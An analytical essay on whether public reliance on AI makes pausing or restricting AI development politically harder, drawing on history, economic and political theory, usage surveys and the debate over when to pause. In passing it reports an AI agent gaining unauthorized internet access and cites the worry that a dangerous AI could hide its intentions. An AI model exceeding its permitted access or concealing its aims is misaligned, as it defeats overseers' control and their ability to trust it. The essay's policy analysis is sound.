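# Public dependence on AI systems and political support for restricting AI development

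## The claim that dependence will make AI impossible to restrain

ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, now has more than a billion weekly users and several large rivals. As artificial intelligence (AI) of this kind has spread, some researchers, politicians and campaigners have called for limits on it, from mandatory safety tests to a halt in the training of stronger systems, because they think such systems could do great harm. A common argument is that once enough people rely on AI, voters will not accept limits and officials will not impose them, however dangerous the technology becomes. People who want limits and believe this tend to conclude that if limits are not imposed soon, they never will be.

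The claim is that dependence will make limits on AI politically infeasible, meaning that officials who could impose them will not because they expect too much political damage. Older versions of the idea concerned something more drastic.

### Where the claim came from

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, later a well-known English novelist. Butler argued that machines were evolving much as animals do, with usefulness to people playing the part of natural selection, and that every day more people spent their lives tending them. He proposed destroying every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he wrote, the objection would prove "that our servitude has commenced in good earnest". Butler wrote the letter playfully, imagining two steam engines having offspring, but he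 kept the idea, and it became the "Book of the Machines" in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

Butler's reasoning has a flaw that some modern versions share. If every refusal to give up machines counts as proof of servitude, no evidence could count against the claim. Someone might refuse to destroy looms just because cloth is useful. Butler also offered only two options, keeping all machines or none, but a person who will not give up all machines may still be willing to ban a particular new one.

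The idea entered modern arguments about AI through a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The passage comes from a manifesto that *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* published under duress, in the hope of ending the attacks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted it in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which names Kaczynski as the author only on the following page. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage there and reprinted it in an essay for *Wired*.

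*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) reproduces a passage by Kaczynski, which assumes that computer scientists will build machines that do everything better than people can. Kaczynski expected people to drift into dependence on these machines, rather than hand over power deliberately or have machines seize it. He argued that as society grew more complex, people would let machines make more of the decisions, because the machines' decisions would bring better results. Eventually the decisions that keep society running would become too complex for any human to make. By then people could not switch the machines off, because they would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

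Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and one of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. But Joy saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to answer it.

In Kaczynski's scenario, people cannot turn off the machines because they would die without them, and electoral politics plays no part. The claim people make about AI today depends much less on physical need and much more on politics. Politicians might be too afraid of chatbot users to ban chatbots, even if the country could easily do without them. A country could also come to need AI for its power grid and hospitals and still regulate it strictly, as countries do with electricity.

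Joy still argued for restraint, which he called relinquishment. He wanted societies to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and to stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which later treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on. He admitted that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology would be harder cases, because they have obvious commercial uses and those weapons had few. He also thought that the last chance to take control was approaching fast. This worry is close to Collingridge's dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what it will do.

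Joy took his fears to a friend, the computer designer Danny Hillis. Hillis, responding to Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. People who are used to a technology may stop asking for limits on it even if they don't depend on it, and a politician looking at the polls might not be able to tell habit from dependence.

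### The five steps

The modern claim is a chain:

1. People adopt AI.
2. Adoption becomes dependence, so that losing AI would now cost them something real.
3. Dependent people oppose limits on AI.
4. Their opposition reaches officials, through votes, protests, lobbying or polls.
5. Officials give up limits that they would otherwise have imposed.

The claim fails if any of its steps fails. People might use AI constantly but be able to give it up with little trouble. They might depend on it and want strict rules for that very reason, as airline passengers do with aircraft. They might resent a limit but never change their vote over it, or be outnumbered by people who want the limit. Officials might impose the limit despite complaints. The last step also assumes that the government would have restricted AI if users had not depended on it. If a government never meant to restrict AI, because it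 wants the tax revenue or fears falling behind a rival country, we can't infer anything about the power of dependent users from its inaction.

The claim depends on five steps, which can be unlikely to all hold even if each is plausible. If, for illustration, each step had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Even if a step failed, governments might still not restrain AI, because industry money or international rivalry could block limits without the public's help.

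The steps are also matters of degree. The strong version of the claim, that restraint becomes impossible whatever the danger, requires opposition to limits that lasts even after a disaster. A weaker version, that dependence makes some limits more politically damaging for the politicians who impose them, can be true with far less opposition. People often present evidence for the weaker version as if it established the strong one.

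### What counts as dependence

A person, firm or government depends on AI if losing it would leave them meaningfully worse off.

Instrumental dependence comes from building work, study or services around an AI system. For example, a freelance programmer who has taken on twice as many clients since she started using a coding assistant could not meet her deadlines without it. Emotional attachment comes from treating an AI system as a companion, friend or source of support. A man who has talked to the same chatbot every evening since his wife's death might feel he had lost someone if he could no longer use it, even if he found another program that answered equally well.

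Economic dependence is instrumental dependence at the scale of a firm or an industry. A retailer that has closed its call center and handed customer service to AI would have to hire and train new staff before it could stop using AI. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI says its models reach more than two million businesses, though a business that has bought only a few subscriptions may depend on them very little. Shareholders and construction firms also stand to lose money if governments limit AI, but their stake comes from investment, and they would lobby to protect it even if the public had no use for the products.

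Governmental dependence arises when the state relies on AI. A tax office, for example, might use AI to check returns and lay off the inspectors who used to do it. This kind of dependence can discourage limits on AI even if no voters complain, because the officials who would have to impose a limit are among those it would harm.

### What counts as restraint

Restraint here means any public or private limit on AI, from safety rules to a halt in development. These limits differ greatly in what they require of existing users.

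Withdrawal means removing an AI system that people already use, as OpenAI did when it retired its model GPT-4o despite protests from users who were attached to it.

A development pause stops the training of stronger AI systems while existing ones stay available. OpenAI gave a small example in September 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI* reports that the company suspended development of some models after one of its agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, gained unauthorized access to the internet. A few days later, OpenAI held its annual conference and launched a cheaper model, and it was still serving 1.2 billion people a week. One company pausing some of its own work is far less than the industry-wide halt that some campaigners want, but it shows that a company can suspend development of some models while continuing to serve its users.

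Safety requirements are rules an AI developer must meet to build or release a system. A law might require a company to show that a new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon. Rules about release often delay a product that nobody has yet. When OpenAI launched its always-on personal agents, called dots, NDTV reported that regulations were keeping them from individual users in the European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By December, subscribers there could get them too, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Whatever their purpose, the regulations delayed the agents by a couple of months for Europeans who had never had them.

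Data centers are the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. A county can limit them by refusing permission for a new one, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as noise or electricity prices.

A person can consistently oppose one of these and favor another. A student who relies on ChatGPT for every assignment would be angry to lose it next week, but she may also want companies to stop training stronger models, since those might do the job she is studying for. She depends on the system she already has, which a pause would not take away. A man might use a chatbot every day and campaign against a data center near his home. Conversely, a parent could want companion chatbots taken away from teenagers while hoping that medical AI improves as fast as possible.

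Restrictions on AI development can also affect the systems people already use. A shortage of data centers could raise prices or tighten usage caps, and a safety rule that covers existing systems could force a company to withdraw one. Firms that have planned around next year's model would experience a pause as a loss, even though they would lose nothing they already had. Still, anger about the withdrawal of an existing system does not by itself show that people would oppose a pause on new ones, and much of the confusion about dependence comes from assuming that it does.

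### How many people use AI, and what that leaves out

AI systems are already widely used. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, according to company disclosures collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in late 2025. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions against comparing those figures with ChatGPT's, because a monthly count includes people who use the assistant only once a month.

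*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 U.S. adults from February. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) found that 51% did not use chatbots, 25% used them several times a week or less, and 24% used them every day, including 4% who did so almost constantly. According to Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026), about a third of adults under 50 were daily users, compared with 19% of those aged 50 to 64 and 7% of those 65 and over. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which could explain part of the increase since earlier surveys.

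People mostly use chatbots for practical things. About four in ten adults looked up information with them and 38% of employed adults used them for work tasks, while one in ten turned to them for emotional support and fewer for companionship. Use is higher in workplace surveys that cover AI in general. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp (2026) reported for the polling company Gallup that 52% of American employees used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Daily use was much rarer, at 16% in August, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

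These numbers measure how often people use AI, not how badly they would be affected if they could no longer use it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every evening could go back to a cookbook tomorrow, while an accountant who uses one for only two busy weeks a year might lose a client without it. When several assistants are of similar quality, a user who loses one may need only an afternoon to adjust to another, but losing all of them at once would be more disruptive. Some people also depend on AI without using a chatbot themselves, because their employer or bank depends on it.

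Payment is slightly better evidence of dependence, but still weak. Mediasat reported that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT through consumer or business plans, or roughly one in twelve weekly users. Someone who personally pays $20 a month presumably values the service at least that much. Free users haven't shown what they would pay if they had to, and employees on company plans haven't shown much either.

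The best sign that use might be turning into dependence comes from OpenAI's own records. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people who had been on ChatGPT for six months sent 50% more messages a day than when they joined, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Growing instrumental dependence would produce this pattern, but so would growing familiarity. The count of tasks is cumulative, so it can only go up, and the analysis left out people who sent no messages in their first 28 days. It also covered only accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and stopped at the end of May 2026, so only people who joined in the first few weeks of that period could count towards the six-month figure.

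The Pew survey offers modest evidence about the third step, from dependence to opposition, because it shows that some people use chatbots and still think AI is advancing too fast. About two-thirds of American adults said AI was advancing too fast, and about half used chatbots, so at least 15% of all adults, or roughly three in ten chatbot users, must belong to both groups. However, thinking that AI is advancing too fast does not imply that someone would vote for a pause, and many of these users may not be dependent on AI in any serious sense.

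## Why reliance could protect a technology from limits, and why it might not

The theories behind the claim that reliance could protect a technology from limits predate ChatGPT, and each explains only part of how adoption could make restrictions politically infeasible. David Collingridge and Brian Arthur explained how a technology becomes hard to change once people have adopted it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained why people might object strongly to losing it. Political scientists explained how such objections could reach officials. Other theories suggest that users will stay quiet or even ask for rules.

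### The dilemma of control

Collingridge, a researcher on technology policy, described the "dilemma of control" in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, a government could easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify doing so. Later the harms become clear, but by then firms and households rely on the technology. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his summary of this later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

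This hardening, called entrenchment, also comes from how a technology is planned and built. Collingridge studied nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and found that technologies were hard to correct when they took a long time to build, came in large units, needed a lot of capital and relied on specialized infrastructure. Large AI data centers have much in common with these projects. He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners who feared shortages built generously, consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and the resulting demand seemed to prove the planners right. AI could become entrenched in the same way if construction exceeds what users have asked for.

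*Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a more political version of the dilemma, in which groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct control. This version is closer to the modern claim about AI, although the groups could be investors and suppliers as easily as users.

As Genus and Stirling recount, Collingridge advised governments to keep late control possible by keeping several technical options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, moving in small steps and continuing to monitor technologies after they became entrenched. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the assumptions about time, knowledge and power behind the dilemma. The assumption about time matters a lot for AI, because companies release it in generations. Chatbots in general are well past the early stage, but a model that nobody has trained yet is still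 in it, and no one has built a business around it. The generations are not fully separate, since chips, staff and customers carry over from one to the next.

If Collingridge was right, the same limit should cost more and take longer the later a government adopts it. A government that quickly and cheaply restricted a product most of its citizens already used would be a counterexample. A slow and expensive restriction would fit the dilemma but also show that control was still possible.

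### Increasing returns and lock-in

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the economist Brian Arthur asked how one technology drives out another and whether the winner has to be the better one. In his model, people take turns choosing between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

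Suppose the first group gets 10 from A and 8 from B before anyone else has chosen, the second group has the opposite preference, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first each person picks their favorite. Because the two groups arrive in random order, the lead shifts back and forth. But once B is more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth more than 2, so even people who prefer A choose B. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead keeps growing. If a few more people who prefer A had happened to come early, A would have won.

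Arthur called this lock-in. When B is 200 adopters ahead, a person who prefers A still gets 18 more from B than from A. A tax of 1 on B would change nobody's choice, and B's advantage grows with every new adopter. The same tax could have decided which one won when they had nearly equal numbers of adopters. Arthur therefore thought that governments that favor one technology should act early.

Arthur identified four conditions that favor lock-in, and AI could meet all of them. A hospital pays high set-up costs to connect its records to one assistant. Learning effects arise as an analyst finds out which requests give reliable answers. Coordination matters when colleagues share templates and files that work with one product. Expectations matter when buyers choose the supplier they think will still be around in five years.

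However, Arthur's model does not include voters. It explains why people keep choosing a technology when another is available, but they may do so without being willing to fight for it. His best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which spread through typing schools and employers and which hardly anyone loves. The model also does not imply that a ban would fail, because a ban would make the locked-in product unavailable, whereas a small tax would leave it as everyone's best choice.

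The model implies that modest taxes on AI would barely reduce its use once users were locked in. A large fall in use after a small price rise would be evidence against this. If users switched easily between rival assistants, lock-in to any one of them would be weak.

### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is the psychological part of the argument. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value v of a change x as:

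- v(x) = x^α for a gain or no change (x ≥ 0)
- v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss (x < 0)

The exponents α and β describe how quickly people become less sensitive as amounts grow, and λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. To estimate them, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. In one problem, a typical student would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of about $202. The median estimate was 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. With those figures, a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 about −129.

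The well-known estimate of 2.25 for loss aversion (λ) came from a small and unusual group. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares it with later reviews that pooled many studies. One review of gambles put λ at 1.31, and one of consumers' brand choices put it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. A larger 2024 review by Brown and colleagues found a value higher than these but below 2.25. Losses seem to weigh more than gains, though perhaps not by as much as people often assume.

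The theory implies that people would react differently to losing an AI system than to a pause in development. Someone who uses a chatbot every day counts it as part of their reference point, so its withdrawal would be a loss. A better model that does not exist yet is a possible gain, and giving it up should hurt less than losing something of equal value. But for people who already count on the better model, such as firms that have planned around it, a pause would also be a loss.

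The experiments on loss aversion mostly concerned money, and none asked people to vote on chatbots. Voting involves loyalties and fears that a gamble does not. But loss aversion implies something testable, that people will oppose the withdrawal of current AI systems more strongly than a pause on new ones. If they opposed both equally, even when they valued the next generation no more than the current one and had made no plans around it, loss aversion would be a poor guide to this issue.

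### Policy feedback

Opposition still has to reach officials. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993), a review essay by the political scientist Paul Pierson, examines how government programs create the politics that later sustain them, a process known as policy feedback. In Pierson's account, the process starts when a program gives some people a benefit, or "spoils", which gives them a reason to organize and sometimes the money or access to officials that makes organizing easier. After the American Civil War, for example, veterans who received pensions organized to demand better ones.

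Feedback can also work without lobbying, because people make commitments that they cannot easily undo. Ronald Reagan's administration could not move American public pensions to private accounts, partly because current workers were paying for current retirees. Under a private system, those workers would have had to pay for their parents' retirement while also saving for their own. Margaret Thatcher's government did shift British pensions substantially toward private provision. Britain had no mature scheme like the American one, because the Conservative and Labour parties had kept alternating in power before one could develop. Both countries had many pensioners, but Americans had already made more commitments that were hard to undo.

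Government programs are an imperfect analogy for commercial chatbots. The analogy is closest where the state itself provides AI or reorganizes its work around it. If a school system gave every student an AI tutor and cut its teaching staff, parents and administrators would have new reasons to defend the tutor. A family that switches from one chatbot subscription to another has made no such commitment.

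Feedback can also turn people against a program. Middle-class reformers saw the Civil War pensions as a scandal of political patronage, and Pierson notes that this reaction helped hold back federal social spending before the New Deal. New rules can provoke the people they bind. American environmental and safety regulation around 1970 affected so many industries at once that businesses built new lobbies to fight it. A wave of AI adoption could produce organized groups of users, of people harmed by AI, or both. Pierson admitted that nobody knew how common such feedback was, because researchers had mostly collected striking examples.

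If policy feedback were protecting AI from limits, new groups of dependent users should form after adoption and defend it, especially where people have made commitments that are hard to reverse. If AI spread widely but only the companies selling it lobbied against limits, ordinary business lobbying would be enough to explain the opposition, without user dependence.

### Users as political allies of companies

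The theory closest to the modern claim is in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2020), which argues that a few technology companies have "platform power". This influence comes mainly from consumers who have built a company's service into their daily lives, rather than from lobbying or threats to move investment elsewhere. Politicians expect trouble from those consumers if they interfere with the service, so they avoid even considering some rules, and the company may not have to do anything to prevent them.

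Culpepper and Thelen think this protection requires both dependence and affection. Their examples of companies with only one are Lego, which people love but could do without, and U.S. Steel, which the economy once depended on but consumers did not love. A service like Amazon has both. A company with both can also appeal directly to the public, as Uber did when it used its app to direct customers' complaints at city governments.

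One piece of evidence cited to show that people side with platforms is a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, in which 56% of American adults wanted technology companies to restrict false information online and 39% wanted the government to do so. This is weak evidence for the theory, because someone might not want the government to decide what is false and still dislike Facebook.

Culpepper and Thelen also describe the alliance's limits. Consumers need votes where officials make the decision. City governments have often been tough on the home-rental company Airbnb, whose customers mostly live elsewhere. Similarly, most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and have no vote on whether American companies must pause. Courts and independent regulators are also less exposed to users' anger. Facebook spent $45 million on a campaign for a free, limited internet service in India, but the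 telecommunications regulator ruled against the service in 2016.

The alliance can also break. Culpepper and Thelen expect this when an issue sets users' interests against the company's, or when it leads people to think as citizens instead of as consumers. They cite an experiment in Japan in which prompting people to think of themselves as consumers raised support for free trade by up to 9%. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies had been collecting data through the big platforms. Public outrage in Europe helped strengthen a privacy law that the European Parliament was already drafting, and people could want stricter rules for Google while still using it.

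On this account, reliance on AI may or may not protect it from limits. People would tend to think as consumers about the tool they would lose if a proposal would shut down ChatGPT, but as citizens if it would require safety tests after an accident. Culpepper and Thelen allow that consumers may welcome rules that do not effectively shut a platform down, though people who care most about price may be wary of rules that raise prices.

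Their theory predicts that a company that loses the public's trust will start losing regulatory fights even if it keeps its customers. If distrusted AI companies with loyal users kept winning those fights, something other than the alliance with consumers would have to explain it. The theory would also be doubtful if politicians regularly took away popular AI services without suffering a backlash.

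### Why large groups often stay quiet

The economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to doubt that users will do much to oppose limits. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that large groups often fail to organize even when all their members want the same thing, because each member has to spend their own time and money to take part but gets the benefit either way.

Suppose a withdrawal would cost each of 100 million users $100, or $10 billion in all. Protesting would take one user an evening that she values at $20, and might raise the chance of stopping the withdrawal by one in ten million. Her expected gain is a thousandth of a cent, so she stays home. But for a company that stood to lose $1 billion, a campaign that raised its chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth up to $10 million.

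Groups can get around the problem by offering benefits only to members, which Olson called selective incentives. Pierson gives the example of AARP, the American association for older people, which attracted members by selling them health insurance and became a powerful lobby. Swedish unions grew partly because they ran the unemployment funds. An AI company could instead make it easier to take part, by putting a protest button where its users will see it.

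Olson's argument also applies to people who want limits. If a rule made a catastrophe less likely, everyone would benefit, including those who never wrote to a politician. Supporters of safety rules are therefore another large group whose members each have little reason to act. When neither group organizes, companies with billions at stake can dominate.

Users can also matter politically without organizing. Politicians can fear how people will vote even if no one protests, and voting takes much less effort than running a campaign. Olson's argument applies mainly to protests and lobbying. It suggests that millions of casual users will do little to save a tool worth a few dollars a month to each of them unless someone organizes them. People emotionally attached to an AI companion could be an exception, because they have far more than $100 at stake.

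### Resentment, and reliance as a reason to want rules

People can resent something they depend on. Culpepper and Thelen point out that nobody loves their electricity company. In a poll taken just after news broke in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, 56% of American adults named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Google came second, with 5%. Some people may even be in a collective trap, where they use a product because others do but would prefer that nobody used it. Politicians would therefore be seriously mistaken to assume that everyone who uses a product would defend it.

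But resentment does not reliably lead people to support rules. Research on the "privacy paradox" finds that people say they value privacy but give it up for slightly lower prices or a little convenience. An AI user might complain about a company for years and still vote against a rule that doubled the price of a subscription.

Dependence can lead people to want regulation. Households can't go without electricity and often can't choose another supplier, so they want the government to stop the company from overcharging. Similarly, a person with diabetes who needs insulin every day has more reason than most people to want insulin factories inspected and to fear a ban on the drug. If dependence on AI worked this way, heavy users would be among the strongest supporters of rules on safety, price and reliability, but would also strongly oppose withdrawing the technology.

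Culpepper and Thelen think people see the big platforms differently from electricity companies. Amazon and Google felt like an escape from local shops with high prices and information that was hard to find, so consumers saw the government as the threat. AI assistants with free versions and several competitors probably feel more like those platforms today. But a business that has rebuilt its work around one supplier and then sees its bill triple may start to think of AI the way it thinks of electricity.

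Even if dependent users ask for regulation, the rules they want might do little for AI safety. Electricity customers want regulators to keep the power on and the price down. AI customers could want the same and oppose anything that slowed the arrival of better models. Survey evidence that dependent users favor "regulation" is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a pause. If heavy users opposed all rules, even those that protected their own access, the comparison with electricity would fail.

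### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these forces could combine for one voter. She gets a value of 10 from current AI and expects the next generation to add 4. She thinks either withdrawing current AI or pausing development would avoid a risk, and she values avoiding it at 12. She weighs losses double, which is close to Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. For simplicity, the example leaves out the curve in their formula.

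Withdrawal avoids the risk but takes away something she has, so it scores 12 − (2 × 10) = −8, and she opposes it. A pause avoids the same risk and means giving up only a gain she has not received, so it scores 12 − 4 = 8, and she supports it.

| What changes | Withdrawal | Development pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 − 20 = −8 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Current AI is worth 20 to her | 12 − 40 = −28 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
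| She expects a gain of 14 from the next generation | 12 − 20 = −8 | 12 − 14 = −2 |
| She sees the next generation as already promised | 12 − 20 = −8 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| She sees it as promised and expects a gain of 7 | 12 − 20 = −8 | 12 − 14 = −2 |

Doubling the value of current AI makes her much more hostile to its withdrawal but does not by itself change her view of a pause. She turns against a pause once the gain she expects from the next generation of AI passes 12. A promise of that generation moves her reference point, so she feels as if she already has it and weighs its absence double. Any expected gain above 6 is then enough to make her oppose a pause, which gives companies that want to avoid one a reason to announce products early.

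In the example, dependence and expectations are independent, but in real life they may not be. A voter who finds current AI twice as useful might also expect twice as much from the next generation. With values of 20 and 8, the pause would still score 4. With 30 and 12, it would score zero, and if both values grew any further, she would oppose it. Whether reliance erodes support for a pause therefore depends partly on whether people who rely on AI also expect much more from its successors.

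She opposes withdrawal whenever λ is above 1.2, which is below even the lowest of the pooled estimates, so her verdict does not require extreme loss aversion. It depends much more on how she thinks about danger. The example treats the 12 as her final judgment of the risk, but a disaster would be a loss too. If she also weighed that loss double, avoiding it would be worth 24 and she would support withdrawal by 24 − 20 = 4. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them, so two voters who agreed on the odds of an AI catastrophe could still disagree about both limits.

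Using AI every day could also change how risky she thinks it is. If years of harmless conversations lowered her rating of the danger to 3, a pause would score 3 − 4 = −1, even though she had become no more dependent on AI and expected no more from the next model than before. A serious accident could just as easily raise the rating again.

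## The dispute over whether an AI pause gets harder with time

People who want a pause in AI development disagree about when to ask for one. Some want it as soon as possible. Others would wait until AI is closer to being dangerous, so that researchers have the strongest possible AI to help with safety work during the pause. One way to wait is a conditional pause, which would start when tests showed that a model could do certain dangerous things. Waiting makes sense only if a pause will still be politically possible later, so much of the dispute is about whether support for one will grow or shrink as AI spreads.

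### Why waiting could make a pause harder

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argued against waiting until AI reaches human level to pause it. He defined human level as the ability to do most jobs at least as well as skilled people. He first argued that human-level AI would be so valuable that companies would be strongly tempted to keep going, and their lobbyists would fight hard against a pause.

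He also thinks a later pause would be harder to enforce. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up research on stronger AI, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person with the latest model could do work that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors would struggle to find secret projects. A pause could therefore fail even if voters and officials wanted it, although better AI might also help the inspectors.

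Dickens doubts that a responsible company will stay ahead of its rivals and then slow down at the last minute to work on safety, as some people hope. Slowing down would certainly reduce the company's profit, while carrying on would only possibly cause a disaster, and he does not expect its leaders to judge the risk rationally under that pressure. He also argues that AI able to replace human labor would change society so much that a plan made beforehand might no longer work.

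But Dickens concedes that job losses could make a pause easier. He thinks the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it much more if it took people's jobs, perhaps enough to outweigh the economic incentive to keep developing it.

A pause would offer more to people who fear that the next model will replace them than to people who have already lost their jobs, because existing AI would stay in use and those jobs would not return. Some of the support that Dickens hopes for might therefore peak while most people still have jobs to protect and fade by the time AI reaches human level.

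Charlie Guthmann, a reader of Dickens's post, asked how a stock-market listing would affect the difficulty of pausing. If AI companies sold shares to the public, anyone whose pension fund had bought them could lose money in a pause, including people who had never used a chatbot.

### The case for pausing as soon as possible, and the replies

Dickens was adding to the case another researcher, Katja Grace, had made for pausing as soon as possible. Grace was answering people who think opportunities to pause are limited, so that using one now would leave none for later. She thinks a first pause would make a second one easier, because governments would already have set up the means to carry it out and people would have seen that a pause could be done. She believes a major reason people don't support a pause is that they think it is impossible.

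Grace also thinks the public strongly dislikes AI but feels powerless, because it has come to believe that nobody can stop technological progress. She expects people would oppose AI more actively if they saw their institutions change its course. If she is right, a pause could be politically infeasible mainly because everyone believes it is, even if few people depend on AI.

There is some evidence that the public has more power than it thinks. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) quotes Morgan Stanley analysts, who told investors that public pushback was "emerging as a binding constraint", especially on data centers. However, residents who can block a data center near their homes may have no comparable way to stop a company from training a model.

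Grace also argues that waiting for certainty would mean starting a pause very late, because a government cannot stop AI development at a precisely chosen moment and nobody can reliably tell how dangerous each new model is. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, made a similar point in a 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She compared waiting for the right moment to planning to brake just before a cliff without knowing where the cliff is.

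Some people replied to Grace that governments can move fast, and pointed to the controls the US government had just placed on Fable, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. They said that in an emergency the government could order the big companies to stop before it had worked out the details. Others answered that blocking a model's release does not stop its development, and that an international agreement could take years.

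Another reply was that an early pause could backfire. If the danger was still low, industry groups could correctly say that the pause had done little to reduce it. If only one country paused, its rivals would catch up. The person who raised this thought an early pause was about as likely to help the chances of a later one as to hurt them. In *We're Not Ready*, an essay on AI companies' safety policies, Holden Karnofsky was also unsure whether a partial pause would be good, though he would have the whole world pause now if it were up to him.

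One participant in the dispute cited the pandemic as a warning. Before 2020, most people probably accepted that a government might need emergency measures against a disease, but support fell once governments had used them and opponents had time to organize. The participant called this an impression and offered no data. Defenders of Grace answered that lockdowns disrupted nearly everyone's life, while a pause in AI research would barely change most people's. Loss aversion supports their argument, since people would keep the AI they already had. But a successful pause might prevent a disaster that nobody ever saw, and critics could then easily call the pause pointless.

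One skeptic also doubted that the public hates AI, because AI apps have topped the app store charts for years. Downloads of free apps show that many people find AI useful or are curious about it, but not that they want it to advance faster. Many chatbot users in the Pew survey thought it was already moving too fast.

### Whether a pause would ever end

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI policy, worries instead that restrictions could last too long. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. A government might ban it outright, regulate it so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban, or keep extending a temporary pause. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to phase out all its nuclear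 plants.

Barnett expects a pause to be extended by default. If companies had to prove a system was safe before resuming, they might never manage it, because a dangerous AI could hide its intentions. Computing power would also build up during the pause, so governments would hesitate to end it, since doing so could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. He objects to a long pause because it would delay enormous benefits and because, as training became cheaper, enforcing it might require a global police state.

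Some pauses do end, including one of Barnett's own examples. In 1974, scientists began a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and they soon lifted it. The lasting bans he cites, such as those on human cloning and above-ground nuclear tests, took away nothing that ordinary people used. Germans did use nuclear power, but could get electricity from other sources. His cases suggest that a pause on new AI could last, but they are much weaker evidence that a government could withdraw a popular chatbot.

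He also expected public attention to the risks to grow roughly in step with how impressive AI became. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that dependence will wear down support for limits.

Some supporters of a pause argue that stopping AI would be easier than regulating it. They say anyone can understand "stop", whereas regulation depends on technical details that voters can't check and gives officials powers that many people distrust. They expect that once people take AI seriously, they will also worry about jobs, surveillance and human beings becoming obsolete, and could quickly move from wanting almost nothing done to wanting governments to get rid of advanced AI chips.

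Companies use those chips to run existing models as well as to train new ones. Getting rid of them would therefore take AI away from its users, so dependence would matter far more than it would for a pause. A ban on training alone would avoid this, but it would be less simple because a law would have to define which training it covered.

### What writers on AI risk say about reliance

Elmore came closest to saying that dependence itself will end the chance for a pause. In The Inside View interview, her host said that people with AI girlfriends would be distraught if someone blocked the servers for two days, and that this was an argument for pausing fast. Elmore agreed and called the process "entanglement with AI". She thought polls showed strong support for regulation partly because people still saw AI as unnecessary. She expected people to feel warmer toward AI and be less willing to limit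 it once they had a few good uses for it, even if they still thought the risks mattered more.

The host's example involved taking AI girlfriends away, but the pause that Elmore campaigns for would leave them available. Her own argument relies on goodwill, which people can feel toward a product they could easily live without. If she is right, support for limits should fall as more people find uses for AI.

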